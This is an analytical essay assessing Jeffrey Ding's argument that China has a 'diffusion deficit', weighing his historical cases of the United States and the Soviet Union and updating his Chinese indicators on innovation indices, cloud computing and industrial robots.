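# Jeffrey Ding's "The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power": the argument, the evidence and the reception

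## The argument, and the measures of national power it criticised

Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how new technologies shift the balance between great powers. He also writes ChinAI, a newsletter on artificial intelligence in China. In his article *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), he asks, as governments and scholars often do, how strong China is in science and technology and whether that strength could let it overtake the United States. Most people answer by looking at what a country invents, adding up research spending, patents, scientific papers and elite universities. Ding argues that they should give more weight to how widely a country uses new technology, whoever invented it. He concludes that, by that measure, China is "far from being a science and technology superpower".

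Ding thinks overestimating China is harmful. In an interview with Johanna Costigan for the online magazine ChinaFile, he compared inflated estimates of China to the Cold War "missile gap", when American fear of a nonexistent Soviet lead contributed to wasteful spending and an arms race.

Ding circulated the argument as a working paper in August 2022. The *Review of International Political Economy* published it online in 2023 and included it in the first issue of 2024, so citations give either year. The exact date of online publication is less certain. Ding still called the article forthcoming in his written testimony of 24 February 2023, *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*. In his 19 September testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), he cited it without that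 word.

### Definitions, and a steel example

Ding uses "innovation capacity" to mean a state's ability to introduce new products, processes or scientific advances. Diffusion capacity is its ability to spread innovations through its own economy, whether they began at home or abroad. He uses "scientific and technological power" more narrowly than in everyday speech, to mean how well an economy turns technological advance into higher national productivity.

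A state has a diffusion deficit when its innovation capacity is strong but its diffusion capacity is weak, and a diffusion surplus when the reverse is true. Ding applies both terms to rising powers, meaning states that are catching up with the leading state in economic weight. In a passage quoted by the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, Ding writes that a rising power with a deficit "is less likely to sustain its rise than innovation-centric assessments depict". A rising power with a surplus is more likely to sustain its rise than those assessments suggest.

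Ding argues that anyone who judges a country with a diffusion deficit by its patents will expect too much of it. He does not claim that such a country will stagnate. Where a country's capacities to innovate and to spread innovations are about equal, his argument does not change the forecast.

Steel is the clearest example. In the older method, a steelworks poured molten metal into separate moulds, let the ingots set, then reheated and rolled them into shape. A continuous caster draws the metal through a cooled mould in an unbroken strand, which cuts out several steps and saves fuel. The Soviet Union pioneered the process in the mid-1950s, and Japan started five years later. Yet in 1980, according to Ding's working paper, the Soviet Union made 10.7% of its steel by continuous casting, while Japan made 59%.

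The Soviet Union first used the new casting method five years before Japan, but Japan came to cast 59% of its steel this way, five and a half times the Soviet share. If we take 1955 and 1960 as the starting dates, the Soviet share grew by about 0.4 percentage points a year and the Japanese share by about 3. Economists distinguish the adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's first use anywhere and its first use in a given country, from the intensive margin of adoption, which is how heavily the country uses the technology once it has arrived. The new method saves fuel only on the steel that mills actually cast with it, so Japan's higher share matters far more for national productivity than the Soviet head start.

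### Which indicators fall on which side

Ding sorts indicators with a process-outcomes model, which follows technology from the laboratory into the wider economy. It starts with research inputs, such as money for research and development (R&D). These yield direct outputs, chiefly papers and patents. Some of those lead to intermediate outputs, such as a product or process that other firms can buy or copy. The last stage is absorption, when firms across the economy adopt the product or process and change how they work.

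R&D spending, publications and patents fall on the innovation side, because they measure effort and novelty near the start of the chain. Ding also puts two items from the Global Innovation Index (GII), the World Intellectual Property Organization's annual ranking of countries on about 80 indicators, on this side: the quality of a country's top three universities and the R&D spending of its top three firms. Both cover only a few leading institutions, so we can learn almost nothing from them about ordinary firms.

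Diffusion measures include the rates at which businesses adopt cloud computing, industrial robots and smart sensors. They also cover the channels through which knowledge spreads, such as links between universities and businesses. Intermediate outputs fall partly under innovation and partly under diffusion. Under Ding's definitions, the first appearance of a new process is part of innovation capacity, and its spread between firms is part of diffusion capacity.

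This sorting is somewhat imprecise. A count of robots on factory floors measures diffusion itself, while a rating of university–business links measures something that should help diffusion. Ding says indicators of the second kind "correlate strongly" with the capacity to diffuse. That may well be true, but an average that combines adoption with its supposed causes is harder to interpret than an adoption rate alone.

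Analysts favour the early stages partly because, as Ding told Costigan, governments and journals already track R&D budgets, patents and publications, while figures on diffusion take more work to find. In his February 2023 testimony, Ding also said that the path from a new technology's introduction to its effect on productivity is long and uncertain, so early indicators are a poor guide to the eventual effect.

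### Two audits of existing measures

In the working paper, Ding audited two bodies of work to show that the lean towards innovation is widespread. The first was power formulas, which scholars and governments use to combine measures such as population, output and military strength into a single score for a state. He found 25 with a science or technology element and could code 14 of them. Five used only innovation indicators. The other nine used both innovation and diffusion indicators, and six of them favoured innovation while none favoured diffusion.

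Of the 14 formulas that Ding could code, 11 lean towards innovation and three are balanced. He could not code another 11, a large gap that amounts to nearly half of the total. Even if all of those favoured diffusion, they would only equal the number that lean towards innovation, so the finding that power formulas do not favour diffusion looks sound.

The audit of scholarship is smaller. Ding collected 60 journal articles on China and technology and judged that 12 of them assessed China's capabilities in the relevant sense. More than 80% of the 12, or at least ten, favoured innovation indicators. Coding two articles differently would change the percentage by 17 points. Both audits also depend on the sorting of indicators described above, and an indicator such as the number of engineers could reasonably go in either category.

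Ding's testimonies add rougher evidence, based on counting words in official reports. That February, he told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that its 2022 annual report used the word "innovation" 146 times and "diffusion" twice. He told the Senate committee that one of its own reports used "innovation" or "crown jewels" more than ten times, and never used "diffusion" or "adoption". The counts are dramatic, but his argument does not need them and I would not rely on them, because "diffusion" is a specialist's word and a writer can discuss the subject at length as "deployment" or "uptake".

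Whether analysts use the wrong indicators depends on how closely each kind tracks growth.

### The evidence on growth

The best support for Ding comes from the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), they traced the spread of technologies across countries over two centuries. They found that adoption lags, the delays before new technologies reach a country, have converged between poor and rich countries, but that poor countries have fallen further behind in how intensively they use those technologies. Differences in adoption lags account for a significant part of the income divergence of the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity account for that of the twentieth. In a 2013 working paper of the same title, they estimated that these changes in diffusion explain 80% of the divergence between rich and poor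 countries since 1820.

This is the steel example on a world scale. It is good evidence that the use of technology matters, but weaker evidence that diffusion matters more than innovation. The 80% figure comes from a model of adoption and growth, and it compares rich countries with poor ones. The United States and China both invent a great deal, so a result about why poor countries stayed poor does not show which of the two will grow faster.

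Ding answers part of this by arguing that rich countries also rely on knowledge from abroad. He cites the economist Jakob Madsen, who estimated from data on members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, that 93% of their growth in total factor productivity came from knowledge that originated abroad. Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Most of these countries have small or medium-sized economies, however, and the foreign share is probably lower for the United States, which has less to borrow from everyone else.

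Ding relies on Michelle Alexopoulos for the narrower claim that diffusion indicators predict productivity better than innovation indicators do. In his Senate testimony, he credits her with finding that R&D intensity and patenting rates tracked later changes in productivity less well than indicators of activity that spreads information about new products and processes. In *Read All about It!! What Happens Following a Technology Shock?*, Alexopoulos (2011) built new measures of technical change from the number of books published in the field of technology. The counts are positively linked to R&D and scientific knowledge, and they capture when new technologies reach the market. Total factor productivity, investment and, to a lesser extent, labour rise after a jump in the counts.

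Ding's description is not wrong, since a manual for a new machine does spread information. But a burst of new titles marks when a technology goes on sale and does not measure how many firms bought it. In the process-outcomes model, Alexopoulos's indicator covers intermediate outputs, and her result suggests that indicators from later in the chain do better than those from the start. That supports Ding somewhat, but her finding is about business cycles, while his claim is about which states keep growing for decades.

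*Engineering Growth* (Maloney and Valencia Caicedo, 2017) comes closest to comparing the two capacities directly, and it is also the study that has changed most since Ding used it. It compares the incomes of American counties today with their density of engineers in the 1880 census and their average patenting from 1890 to 1910. Because engineers might have settled in places that were going to prosper anyway, the study uses the land-grant colleges that Congress created in 1862, whose locations had little to do with local demand for engineers. A county with an engineer density one standard deviation higher has an income 16% higher today. For patents the figure is 10%. Maloney and Valencia Caicedo read patenting as a sign of invention and engineering as closer to adoption, which is the contrast Ding wants to draw.

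Ding's article cites that 2017 version, although Valencia Caicedo and Maloney had issued a revision, *Engineering Growth*, in August 2020, two years before his working paper. Most of the gap between engineers and patents is gone in the revision. Its abstract gives 10% for both, and its text gives a range of 10 to 15% for engineers. The comparison was never quite fair, because the 2017 version used the land-grant colleges to correct the engineering estimate but had no such correction for patents.

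In the revision, engineers still have a larger effect than patents on many variables related to growth and innovation, and the two economists again interpret engineering as more closely tied to adopting technology than patenting is. But they say engineers represent "innovative capacity", which they define as the ability to absorb new technologies and eventually to invent. Engineers can do both, and the census does not record whether they were adopting technology or inventing it.

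Together, the studies make it hard to defend an index that leaves out the use of technology. They do not show that diffusion deserves more weight than innovation in comparisons between leading states, a claim that depends on Ding's historical cases.

### What the claim covers, and the problem of overlap

Ding restricts his argument to long-run economic growth, specifically whether a rising power can exploit new technology to keep growing faster than its rivals. He told the commission and later the Senate committee that it has less bearing on prestige, control over global supply chains and military power, where a focus on innovation may be right. These are large exceptions. For example, a country that alone can make a vital component can withhold it from others, even if the rest of its factories are backward. Ding still thinks diffusion has some relevance to military power, because a force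 may be the first to field an advanced system and then struggle to adopt it throughout its branches.

Given those limits, the verdict on China applies only to the productivity of its whole economy. It does not cover China's missiles or its control over particular minerals or machine parts.

Diffusion capacity and innovation capacity may be hard to separate. Ding concedes that they often correlate highly, and he calls diffusion and innovation "entangled, overlapping processes". The state that pioneers a method has a head start in spreading it, while a state that imports the method may lack the tacit knowledge behind it. The overlap also affects his indicators. Valencia Caicedo and Maloney cite earlier research stressing that a country needs R&D capacity to absorb technology from elsewhere. If so, R&D spending, the standard indicator of innovation, partly measures diffusion capacity.

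Ding replies that a country's capacity to innovate and its capacity to adopt technology can still diverge widely, because adoption also depends on workforce skills, openness to trade, and institutions that reward technology transfer. Latecomers sometimes adopt faster than pioneers, which the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called the advantages of backwardness. Japan's steel industry is a reasonable example.

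This is a fair reply, but it means Ding's argument depends on how far a country's capacity to innovate differs from its capacity to diffuse innovations. If the two move together, patents and R&D are a tolerable guide to both, and those data are much easier to collect. A separate measure of diffusion adds something only where the gap is wide, and nobody can know how wide it is without measuring diffusion first. Ding identifies three rising powers with a wide gap. He believes the United States had a diffusion surplus in the late nineteenth century, the postwar Soviet Union had a deficit, and China has one today.

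## Two historical tests: the United States from 1860 and the Soviet Union from 1950

Ding tests his argument on the United States between 1860 and 1890 and the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970. He needed rising powers whose capacity to innovate diverged from their capacity to spread innovations, because patents and adoption rates lead to different forecasts only in such cases. If Ding is right, an analyst who looked only at innovation would have underestimated the United States and overestimated the Soviet Union.

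Nobody published innovation rankings in 1880, but Ding told Costigan that he went back to see how countries would have ranked on innovation indicators alone, and whether that gave the right picture. The cases therefore test forecasting methods. Ding has to show that someone who measured diffusion at the time would have made a better forecast, not that diffusion was the only cause of American success or Soviet decline.

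### The United States, 1860–1890

American science was weak by the measures of the day. The best students went to Germany, and in 1883 the physicist Henry Rowland of Johns Hopkins University complained that Americans called telegraphs and electric lights science. Ding's working paper reports that only one American won the Nobel Prize in chemistry between 1901 and 1930, and that American work accounted for 7% of the citations in a leading British review of the field in 1904.

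The United States was much better at putting science to use. The historian David Noble counted about 100 graduates a year from its engineering colleges in 1870 and 4,300 a year just before the First World War. Ding also argues that American academic research had closer ties to commerce than European research did, so new findings reached firms sooner.

Chemical engineering shows how this worked. Industrial chemists had learned their trade one product at a time, studying how to make soda or a particular dye. American engineers began teaching the steps that many processes share, such as grinding, evaporation, distillation and filtration. Arthur D. Little, a consulting chemist, named these steps "unit operations" in a 1915 report to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Someone who could design a distillation column for one liquid could design one for another, so graduates could work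 in oil refining, food processing or papermaking and carry methods between industries. German firms, which led the world in chemical research, usually paired a research chemist with a mechanical engineer. That worked well for dyes but did not create a profession that spread improvements across industries.

By 1900 the United States had the world's largest economy and was overtaking Britain in output per worker, as Ding's theory predicts for a country with a diffusion surplus.

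The dates fit the argument badly, though. MIT began its first course in chemical engineering only in 1888, and Little coined the term "unit operations" after the United States had already caught up. Unit operations may help to explain why the country stayed ahead in the twentieth century, but not how it got ahead. An analyst in Ding's period also could not have used the Nobel Prizes or the 1904 citations, which came later. Rowland's complaint is better evidence because he made it at the time.

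It is also doubtful that the United States was weak at innovation, as opposed to science. Ding's definition of innovation capacity includes new products and processes, and in these years Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone and Thomas Edison opened a commercial power station in New York. The US Patent Office granted about 12,000 patents in 1870 and 25,000 in 1890. An analyst who counted patents would have been rightly optimistic about the United States. Maloney and Valencia Caicedo's study of American counties linked patents, as well as engineers, to later income. So the American case is good evidence against judging a country by its Nobel Prizes and citations, but much weaker evidence against using innovation indicators in general.

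Other causes could have produced the same outcome. American manufacturers had a huge home market, high tariffs against foreign rivals, and cheap coal and ore. The economic historian Stephen Broadberry, whose work Ding cites, found that the United States overtook Britain mainly by moving workers out of farming and by raising productivity in services. American manufacturers were already well ahead of British ones in 1870. Some of the gains in services did come from the diffusion of telegraphs, typewriters and new office methods, but engineering colleges had little to do with that.

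A large market also makes expensive machinery worth buying, so market size may have caused both the diffusion and the growth. This is a limited objection to Ding's claim about forecasting, since adoption rates would still have helped predict growth. It is a stronger objection to any advice that a country should train engineers in order to grow like the United States.

### The Soviet Union, 1950–1970

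The Soviet Union looked strong on the indicators that had made the United States look weak in the earlier case. According to Ding's working paper, the Soviet Union spent 3.28% of its national product on research and development in 1970, against 2.57% in the United States. It also trained so many scientists and engineers that Americans worried about a "scientific manpower gap".

The spending figures make Soviet research spending look larger than it was relative to American spending, because the Soviet economy was much smaller. Marc Trachtenberg's *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018) cites a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimate that Soviet output was about 51% of American output in 1969. By that estimate, Soviet research spending was roughly two-thirds of the American total.

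Ding contrasts these figures with a June 1969 report by the CIA's economists, *The Technological Gap: The USSR vs the US and Western Europe*, which the CIA's *Transmittal of OER Reports (Classified)* lists as "Secret". An internal history that the CIA released in 2023 summarises the findings. The economists found no major branch of Soviet industry in which the average level of technology matched that of the United States or Western Europe. They estimated that the Soviet Union got about a third as much output as the United States from each unit of labour and capital, and a little over three-fifths as much as Western Europe. The gap had narrowed somewhat in the 1950s, but it was widening again.

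The CIA economists expected the Soviet Union to fall further behind in "the average level of technology in use", which is close to what Ding means by diffusion. They were right. According to figures Trachtenberg collects, total factor productivity grew by 0.8% a year in the 1960s, by 0.1% in the 1970s and not at all in the 1980s. This is the best evidence from either case, because the economists made the forecast before the worst of the slowdown.

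Computers illustrate the problem. In a 1967 study quoted in the CIA history, the agency's analysts estimated that Soviet computer technology was about five years behind American technology. But the Soviet Union had fewer than 500 computers processing economic data, all of them outdated, while the United States had more than 15,000. As many as three million Soviet workers processed the data largely by hand. The gap in use was this wide partly because the Soviet Union had reserved its computers for military and scientific work.

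Ding's other example is the oxygen converter, a furnace that blows oxygen into molten iron to burn off the carbon. It makes a batch of steel in under an hour, while the older open-hearth furnace took most of a working day. Ding reports that converters accounted for only 12% of Soviet steel, though the share later rose. *Converter steelmaking in the USSR*, a paper from the early 1970s in the files of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, gives it as 17.2% for 1970, with about 30% expected by 1975. Soviet adoption was still slow, as American mills made nearly half their steel in oxygen converters by 1970 and Japanese mills nearly four-fifths.

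But steel is an unreliable test of a whole economy. *On the Explanation of the Efficient Diffusion of Steel Technology Across Nations*, a paper by Federal Trade Commission economists, notes that economists also accused American steelmakers of adopting the oxygen furnace and continuous casting too slowly. Slow adoption in that one industry would not show that the United States as a whole was bad at diffusion.

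A broader study, *The Technological Level of Soviet Industry* (1977), edited by Ronald Amann, Julian Cooper and R. W. Davies, covered nine technologies. In most of them, the researchers found no sign that the gap with the West had narrowed substantially in the previous 15 to 20 years. This was true of the spread of new technology, as Ding's theory requires, but also of prototypes and first commercial use, which are stages of innovation.

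The CIA's 1969 report raises the same difficulty. Its economists judged that the West was ahead in research spending and worker education, although they did not think these differences could explain the whole gap. If they were right, the Soviet Union was behind in both inventing and using technology, except in a few fields such as weapons and space. It would still have had a diffusion deficit if it was further behind in using technology, as it seems to have been with computers, but the contrast is less sharp than Ding's spending figures suggest.

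### Why Soviet factories avoided new technology

Soviet managers had good reasons to avoid new production processes. A manager earned bonuses by meeting an output target, usually set as a quantity. Installing a new process meant stopping production for weeks and depending on suppliers who might not deliver, so the manager risked missing the target. If the new process worked, planners would often raise the next year's target, and the manager would have to work harder for the same bonus. Soviet factories also rarely faced the threat of losing customers to a competitor that adopted a better process, as firms in a market economy can.

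Foreign technology faced further barriers. Joseph Berliner, an American specialist on the Soviet economy whom Trachtenberg quotes, wrote in 1973 that technical knowledge crosses borders through people, products and publications, in descending order of effectiveness. The Soviet Union relied most on publications and least on people. Its engineers could read about a Western process, but few could spend a year in a plant that used it.

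The CIA's economists blamed central management above all. This supports Ding's account of why diffusion was slow, but it makes the effect of diffusion hard to isolate, because central planners also sent capital to the wrong places and set prices that gave managers little information about what customers wanted. Such an economy might have stagnated even if its factories had adopted new machines quickly.

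### Other explanations for the slowdown

Ding deals with alternative factors in footnotes. For the Soviet case he cites Trachtenberg, whose evidence weakens the rival explanation that military spending slowed growth. In 1964 the CIA blamed military spending for much of the slowdown, but by 1970 its analysts had changed their minds. The military share of Soviet output had fallen from about 15% during the Korean War to about 9% in the early 1960s, while growth was slowing, and the share going to investment had risen. Military work may still have held back the civilian economy by taking the best researchers and equipment, as it did with computers.

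Diminishing returns are harder to dismiss. The Soviet Union had grown by adding capital much faster than workers. Abram Bergson, a Harvard economist, saw by the mid-1960s that this could not last. If investment stays at a fixed share of national income, the capital stock eventually grows no faster than income. To keep capital growing faster, planners would have had to keep raising that share, leaving less for consumers. Each additional machine also added less output, because there were fewer workers to run it. Standard productivity estimates may even show this as slow technical progress if they overstate how easily machines can replace workers.

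Soviet planners had also used up some easy gains by importing the simpler foreign technologies and developing the most accessible resources. This explanation overlaps with Ding's, since borrowing technology is part of diffusion, but it implies that growth would have slowed somewhat even under better institutions.

It is also unclear how far innovation indicators misled people at the time. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told Congress in 1959 that the gap between the Soviet and American economies would narrow dangerously by 1970 if Soviet industry kept growing at 8 or 9% a year. He was extrapolating from output, not patents. Economists became pessimistic about the Soviet economy in the mid-1960s, when they saw productivity growth fall, without using a general measure of diffusion. The manpower scare fits Ding's account better, because Americans did treat numbers of scientists and engineers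 as a sign of future power.

### Engineers, and the choice of cases

The manpower gap poses a different problem for Ding's argument, because he counts American engineers as evidence of diffusion capacity but Soviet science and engineering graduates as evidence of innovation capacity. If he had treated Soviet engineers as he treated American ones, the Soviet Union would have looked strong at diffusion on this measure, and his theory would have predicted a continued rise.

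Ding discusses the manpower gap in a footnote. He also cites the historian David Kaiser, who found that Americans had exaggerated the gap by repeating headline totals without their caveats. Kaiser's finding implies a smaller Soviet lead, but it does not settle whether engineers count towards innovation capacity or diffusion capacity.

The CIA's 1969 report suggests a better answer, which is that a country's capacity to spread technology may depend on how broadly it trains its engineers and whether they can move between firms. The report criticised Soviet universities for training engineers in narrow specialities, whereas American chemical engineers learned methods they could use in many industries. If so, a simple count of engineers is a poor indicator of diffusion, in the nineteenth-century United States as much as in the Soviet Union.

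Finally, two cases are few, and Ding knew how both had ended when he chose the countries, periods and indicators. Random guessing would get two such outcomes right one time in four. A stronger test would score both capacities for every rising power of the last two centuries, using only data from the time, and then compare the scores with later growth. Germany would be a hard case because it led the world in chemistry and had no equivalent of the American chemical engineer, yet it grew faster than Britain until 1914. Japan would be another, since it excelled at adopting new steel technology and then stagnated after 1990. Ding addresses Japan in his later book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), arguing that it was slow to spread computing through its economy. To explain Germany, he would need to show that it was good at spreading technology in fields other than chemistry.

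## Measuring China: the 2014 to 2020 data, and the same indicators since

In 2011 the political scientist Michael Beckley compared China with the United States on a long list of indicators and concluded that the American lead would last. Ding opens his case on China by updating 20 of Beckley's science and technology indicators. On 14 of the 15 that measure innovation, China had since closed much of the gap. Based on those 15 alone, Beckley would seem to have been far too optimistic about the American lead.

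Ding contrasts the innovation indicators with a measure of diffusion, Chinese firms' spending on absorbing imported technology. After buying a foreign machine or licence, a firm spends this money to learn how the technology works and adapt it. This spending fell while the innovation indicators rose.

That is weak evidence, because a firm that imports less technology has less to absorb, and by the late 2010s Chinese suppliers made many of the machines that factories had once bought from Germany or Japan. Lower spending could reflect either neglect or a need that had passed. The update shows much more convincingly that China had caught up in innovation than that it lagged in diffusion. To show a lag, Ding needed more diffusion indicators, and he found them in the GII.

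### Splitting the index in two

The GII is convenient because WIPO already collects both kinds of indicator and ranks every country on each. Ding sorted the 2020 edition's indicators using the process-outcomes model and dropped those that did not clearly fit either group. He then averaged China's world ranks within each group, weighting every indicator equally. A country that came 2nd, 10th and 30th on three indicators would have an average rank of 14.

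In his February 2023 testimony, Ding gave these averages for China and the United States. The differences follow by subtraction.

| | Average rank, innovation | Average rank, diffusion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |
| China's distance behind | 1.9 | 20.3 | 18.4 |

On innovation China is about two places behind the United States, and on diffusion about 20. This is Ding's main numerical result.

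The United States also drops, by 15 places, and Ding does not think it has a problem that threatens its growth. We should expect some drop, because both countries rank near the top on innovation and so have more room to fall than to rise on almost any other group of indicators. If the American drop is normal for a leading country, about 18 of China's 33 places remain to explain. That is still a lot, but one country is a poor baseline. Averages for Germany, South Korea and the rest of the top 20 would show whether China's drop is unusual.

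Ding repeated the exercise on the 2014 and 2017 editions and again found China's diffusion rank well below its innovation rank. The gap also remained when he treated tertiary enrolment differently, a check he made because a large student population could help a country both invent and adopt technologies. He then used the World Economic Forum's Global Competitiveness Index (GCI), where China averaged about 15th on innovation and 44th on diffusion.

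The similar results from the two indices are reassuring, but the indices are not fully independent, because WIPO takes some of its indicators from the same survey of business executives that the World Economic Forum uses.

### Problems with average ranks

The objections below come from working through WIPO's own figures. Ding's published critics argue with him mainly about AI.

A rank does not show how far apart countries are. In WIPO's *China ranking in the Global Innovation Index 2024* (2024), China scores 89.6 out of 100 for access to information and communications technology (ICT) but ranks only 66th, because 65 countries score between 89.6 and 100. Its top three universities score 84.2, which ranks fifth. An average of ranks treats this 61-place gap as a large difference in performance, even though China is fairly close to the maximum on ICT access. The overall ranking has the same problem.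 In WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025), 0.4 points separate the Netherlands in 8th place from China in 10th, while 3.4 points separate Switzerland in first place from Sweden in second.

Size also distorts the comparison, because it tends to raise a large country's innovation scores and lower its diffusion scores. Two of Ding's innovation indicators cover a country's top three firms and top three universities, and a country of 1.4 billion people has many more candidates for those places than a small one. China came second in 2024 for the R&D spending of its top firms, led by Huawei with about €21 billion, but 43rd for researchers per million people. Many possible diffusion indicators are shares of trade or of national output, and large economies tend to do badly on these because they do most of their business at home. China came 84th for foreign direct investment as a share of output.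 Size probably explains part of the American drop too.

Sorting the indicators takes a lot of judgement, as a rough repeat of the exercise on the 2024 table shows. The groups below are not Ding's, so the averages do not update his figures.

| Group | China's rank on each indicator, 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Researchers 43, R&D spending 14, R&D performed by business 13, top three firms 2, top three universities 5, patents 2, international patent applications 14, patent families 23, articles 32, citations (H-index) 8 | 15.6 |
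| Diffusion: use of technology, and links between organisations | ICT access 66, ICT use 33, software spending 28, university–industry collaboration 8, clusters 1 | 27.2 |
| Diffusion: imports, investment and deals | Foreign investment 84, joint ventures and alliances 75, ICT services imports 72, payments for intellectual property 26, high-tech imports 8 | 53.0 |

China averages about 40th across all ten diffusion indicators, some 25 places below its innovation average. The gap shrinks to about 12 places if only the five indicators of use and links are counted. The deficit is therefore still there in 2024, but adding measures of foreign trade and investment roughly doubles it. Those measures track ways technology might enter China and are weak evidence of whether firms there use it.

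Ding was right to sort the GII's indicators himself instead of relying on WIPO's headings. China came 14th in the group called "knowledge diffusion", helped by first place for high-tech exports. But that indicator measures technology sold abroad, such as phones assembled in a Chinese factory, rather than how other Chinese firms work.

One of Ding's diffusion indicators, the links between universities and businesses, now counts against his argument. In *US May Be Overstating China's Technological Prowess*, he told Costigan that Chinese universities and companies work together less than American ones because government institutes do so much of the research. He pointed to the low share of AI papers with authors from both a university and a company. But in 2024 China ranked 8th in the world for university–industry collaboration.

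That rank comes from a survey in which executives rate their own country, and a Chinese manager may have a different standard from a Swiss one. Of the 78 indicators in WIPO's *Appendix III* (2024), 63 are hard data, ten are composite indices and five are survey questions, including those on collaboration and on clusters of related firms. But China also came 4th on a hard measure, the share of publications that public researchers write with industry. Across all fields, it is hard to argue from the GII that Chinese universities and companies collaborate unusually little, though AI may be an exception.

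In 2024 WIPO also had no Chinese figures for eight indicators, and another 11 figures were out of date. The missing figures included the share of firms that offer formal training and the share of workers in knowledge-intensive jobs, two of the more useful clues to how well a country can absorb new technology.

National averages also hide rich regions. IPWatchdog's *China Outshines U.S. With More Top Innovation Clusters* (2026) reports that China has 25 of the world's top 100 innovation clusters and the United States 20, with Shenzhen–Hong Kong–Guangzhou in first place. WIPO ranks clusters by research activity, which does not show how well firms in Guangdong use technology, but the ranking suggests that the average Chinese household's internet connection is a poor guide to the factories that compete with American ones. The national average is still the right measure for Ding's question, which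 concerns the whole economy, including poor provinces.

The hardest problem is accounting for income. Liu (2026), in *保持全球前十 全球创新指数折射中国创新活力*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua that Carsten Fink, WIPO's chief economist, said China's place in the 2026 ranking was far above what its output per person would predict. China's diffusion rank may also be higher than its income would predict. Roughly 70 countries are richer than China per head, and Comin and Mestieri found that poorer countries generally use technology less intensively, so an average of 47th looks respectable for a middle-income country. It is low compared with the United States and with China's own innovation rank, which are the comparisons Ding makes. But a middle-income country that uses technology less than rich ones can also grow by catching up if it adopts quickly, and a single year's ranking can't be used to tell how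 quickly it is adopting.

### The index since 2020

China rose from 14th in the overall GII in 2020 to 10th in 2025. It kept that place in 2026, when the United States was again third, according to Yicai Global's *China Retains 10th Spot in WIPO Ranking of World’s Most Innovative Economies* (2026).

The rise is weak evidence about diffusion. Bela reports in *Does Switzerland beat China in innovation?* that China ranked first in the world for "knowledge and technology outputs" in 2025, largely because of its scientific productivity, patent applications and high-tech exports. China's research spending has also kept growing, from 2.4% of national output in 2021 to 2.8% in 2025. Ding's description of China as strong in innovation is therefore truer now than when he wrote it.

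Small changes in rank mean little. WIPO's confidence interval for China's rank in 2024 ran from 6th to 12th, and its *GII 2025 results* (2025) warns that changes in method and available data affect comparisons between years. The indicators change too. WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2026* (2026) adds one for foreign investment in research and high technology, and it covers 139 economies, six more than in 2024. Updating Ding's averages would require using only indicators that appear in every edition.

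### Internet access, cloud computing and factory software

Ding supports the averages with more direct evidence on ICT. He told both the commission and the Senate committee that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt digital factories, industrial robots, smart sensors and key industrial software. He acknowledged exceptions, such as mobile payments and high-speed rail, but thought they were not typical.

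Ding's broadest figure is China's rank on the ICT Development Index, published by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Citing the ITU's 2017 report, he ranks China 83rd, 67 places behind the United States. But that report lists China as 80th and the United States as 16th, a gap of 64 places. Ding's figure appears to be China's rank for 2016, which the report prints beside the 2017 rank.

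The slip is minor, but the index also measures almost nothing about business, which matters more. Its 11 indicators include landline and mobile subscriptions, households with a computer, and secondary school enrolment, but none counts the use of technology in factories or offices. So a country with many poor villages will score poorly even if its manufacturers are very modern.

The rank is also old, though Ding still gave it in the present tense in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (September 2024). The ITU published no new edition of the index for several years after 2017, and its revised index in 2023 scored countries without ranking them. The nearest substitutes are the two ICT measures in the GII, which also draw on ITU data and ranked China 66th for access and 33rd for use in 2024. So China still trails most rich countries in access, but 83rd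 is no longer a fair description of its position.

Ding's point about cloud computing has held up better. Firms that use the cloud rent computing power and software over the internet instead of buying their own servers, which gives small businesses a cheap way to get modern software. In his Senate testimony, Ding said that American firms had an average cloud adoption rate of over 85% in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate. A figure that high probably describes fairly large firms, since most American businesses have only a handful of employees. Still, nobody seriously disputes that the United States was ahead.

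China's cloud market has grown fast since then. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, valued it at 829 billion yuan in 2024, about a third more than the year before. That is roughly $115 billion, or 0.6% of China's output. American firms still spend considerably more, both in total and relative to output. Cloud services are cheaper in China, so the spending figures somewhat overstate the gap in use.

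There is no good comparison of factory software in the two countries. China's industry ministry reports that 52% of key production processes in major industrial firms were under digital control in 2020, and 62% in 2023. The share of such firms using digital design tools rose from 73% to about 80%. These are respectable increases, but the figures cover selected firms and leave out the small and medium-sized ones that Ding is mostly concerned with. The GII ranks China 28th in 2024 for software spending, at 0.4% of output. This understates use, because some copies are unlicensed and prices are low. Even so, it is reasonable to think that Ding's statement about software still holds, especially for smaller firms.

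Ding's sources for business technology were Chinese reports from 2019 and 2020. One came from the research institute of Alibaba, China's largest seller of cloud services. Alibaba therefore has an interest in telling Chinese businesses that they are behind, although it also has better data than most outsiders.

### Industrial robots

The article is most clearly out of date on robots. The usual measure is robot density, the number of industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, put China at 187 in 2019 and the United States at 228, so it was fair to say when Ding's sources appeared that Chinese factories were behind.

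The International Federation of Robotics counted 322 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in China in 2021 and 274 in the United States. By 2023 China had 470 and the United States 295. In 2024 Chinese factories installed about 295,000 robots, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000. Ding repeated his statement about slow adoption in testimony in 2023 and in his 2024 essay, but by then it no longer described Chinese manufacturers.

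The density figures make China look more automated than it is, though. China had about 1.76 million robots at work in 2023, so a density of 470 per 10,000 workers implies some 37 million manufacturing workers. Wider counts, which include small workshops, put the number above 100 million. Dividing by 100 million gives a density of about 175, well below the American figure. The robots are also concentrated in a few industries, above all electronics and cars. Ding could therefore still argue that China has fewer robots per manufacturing worker than the United States, but not that it has been slow to adopt them.

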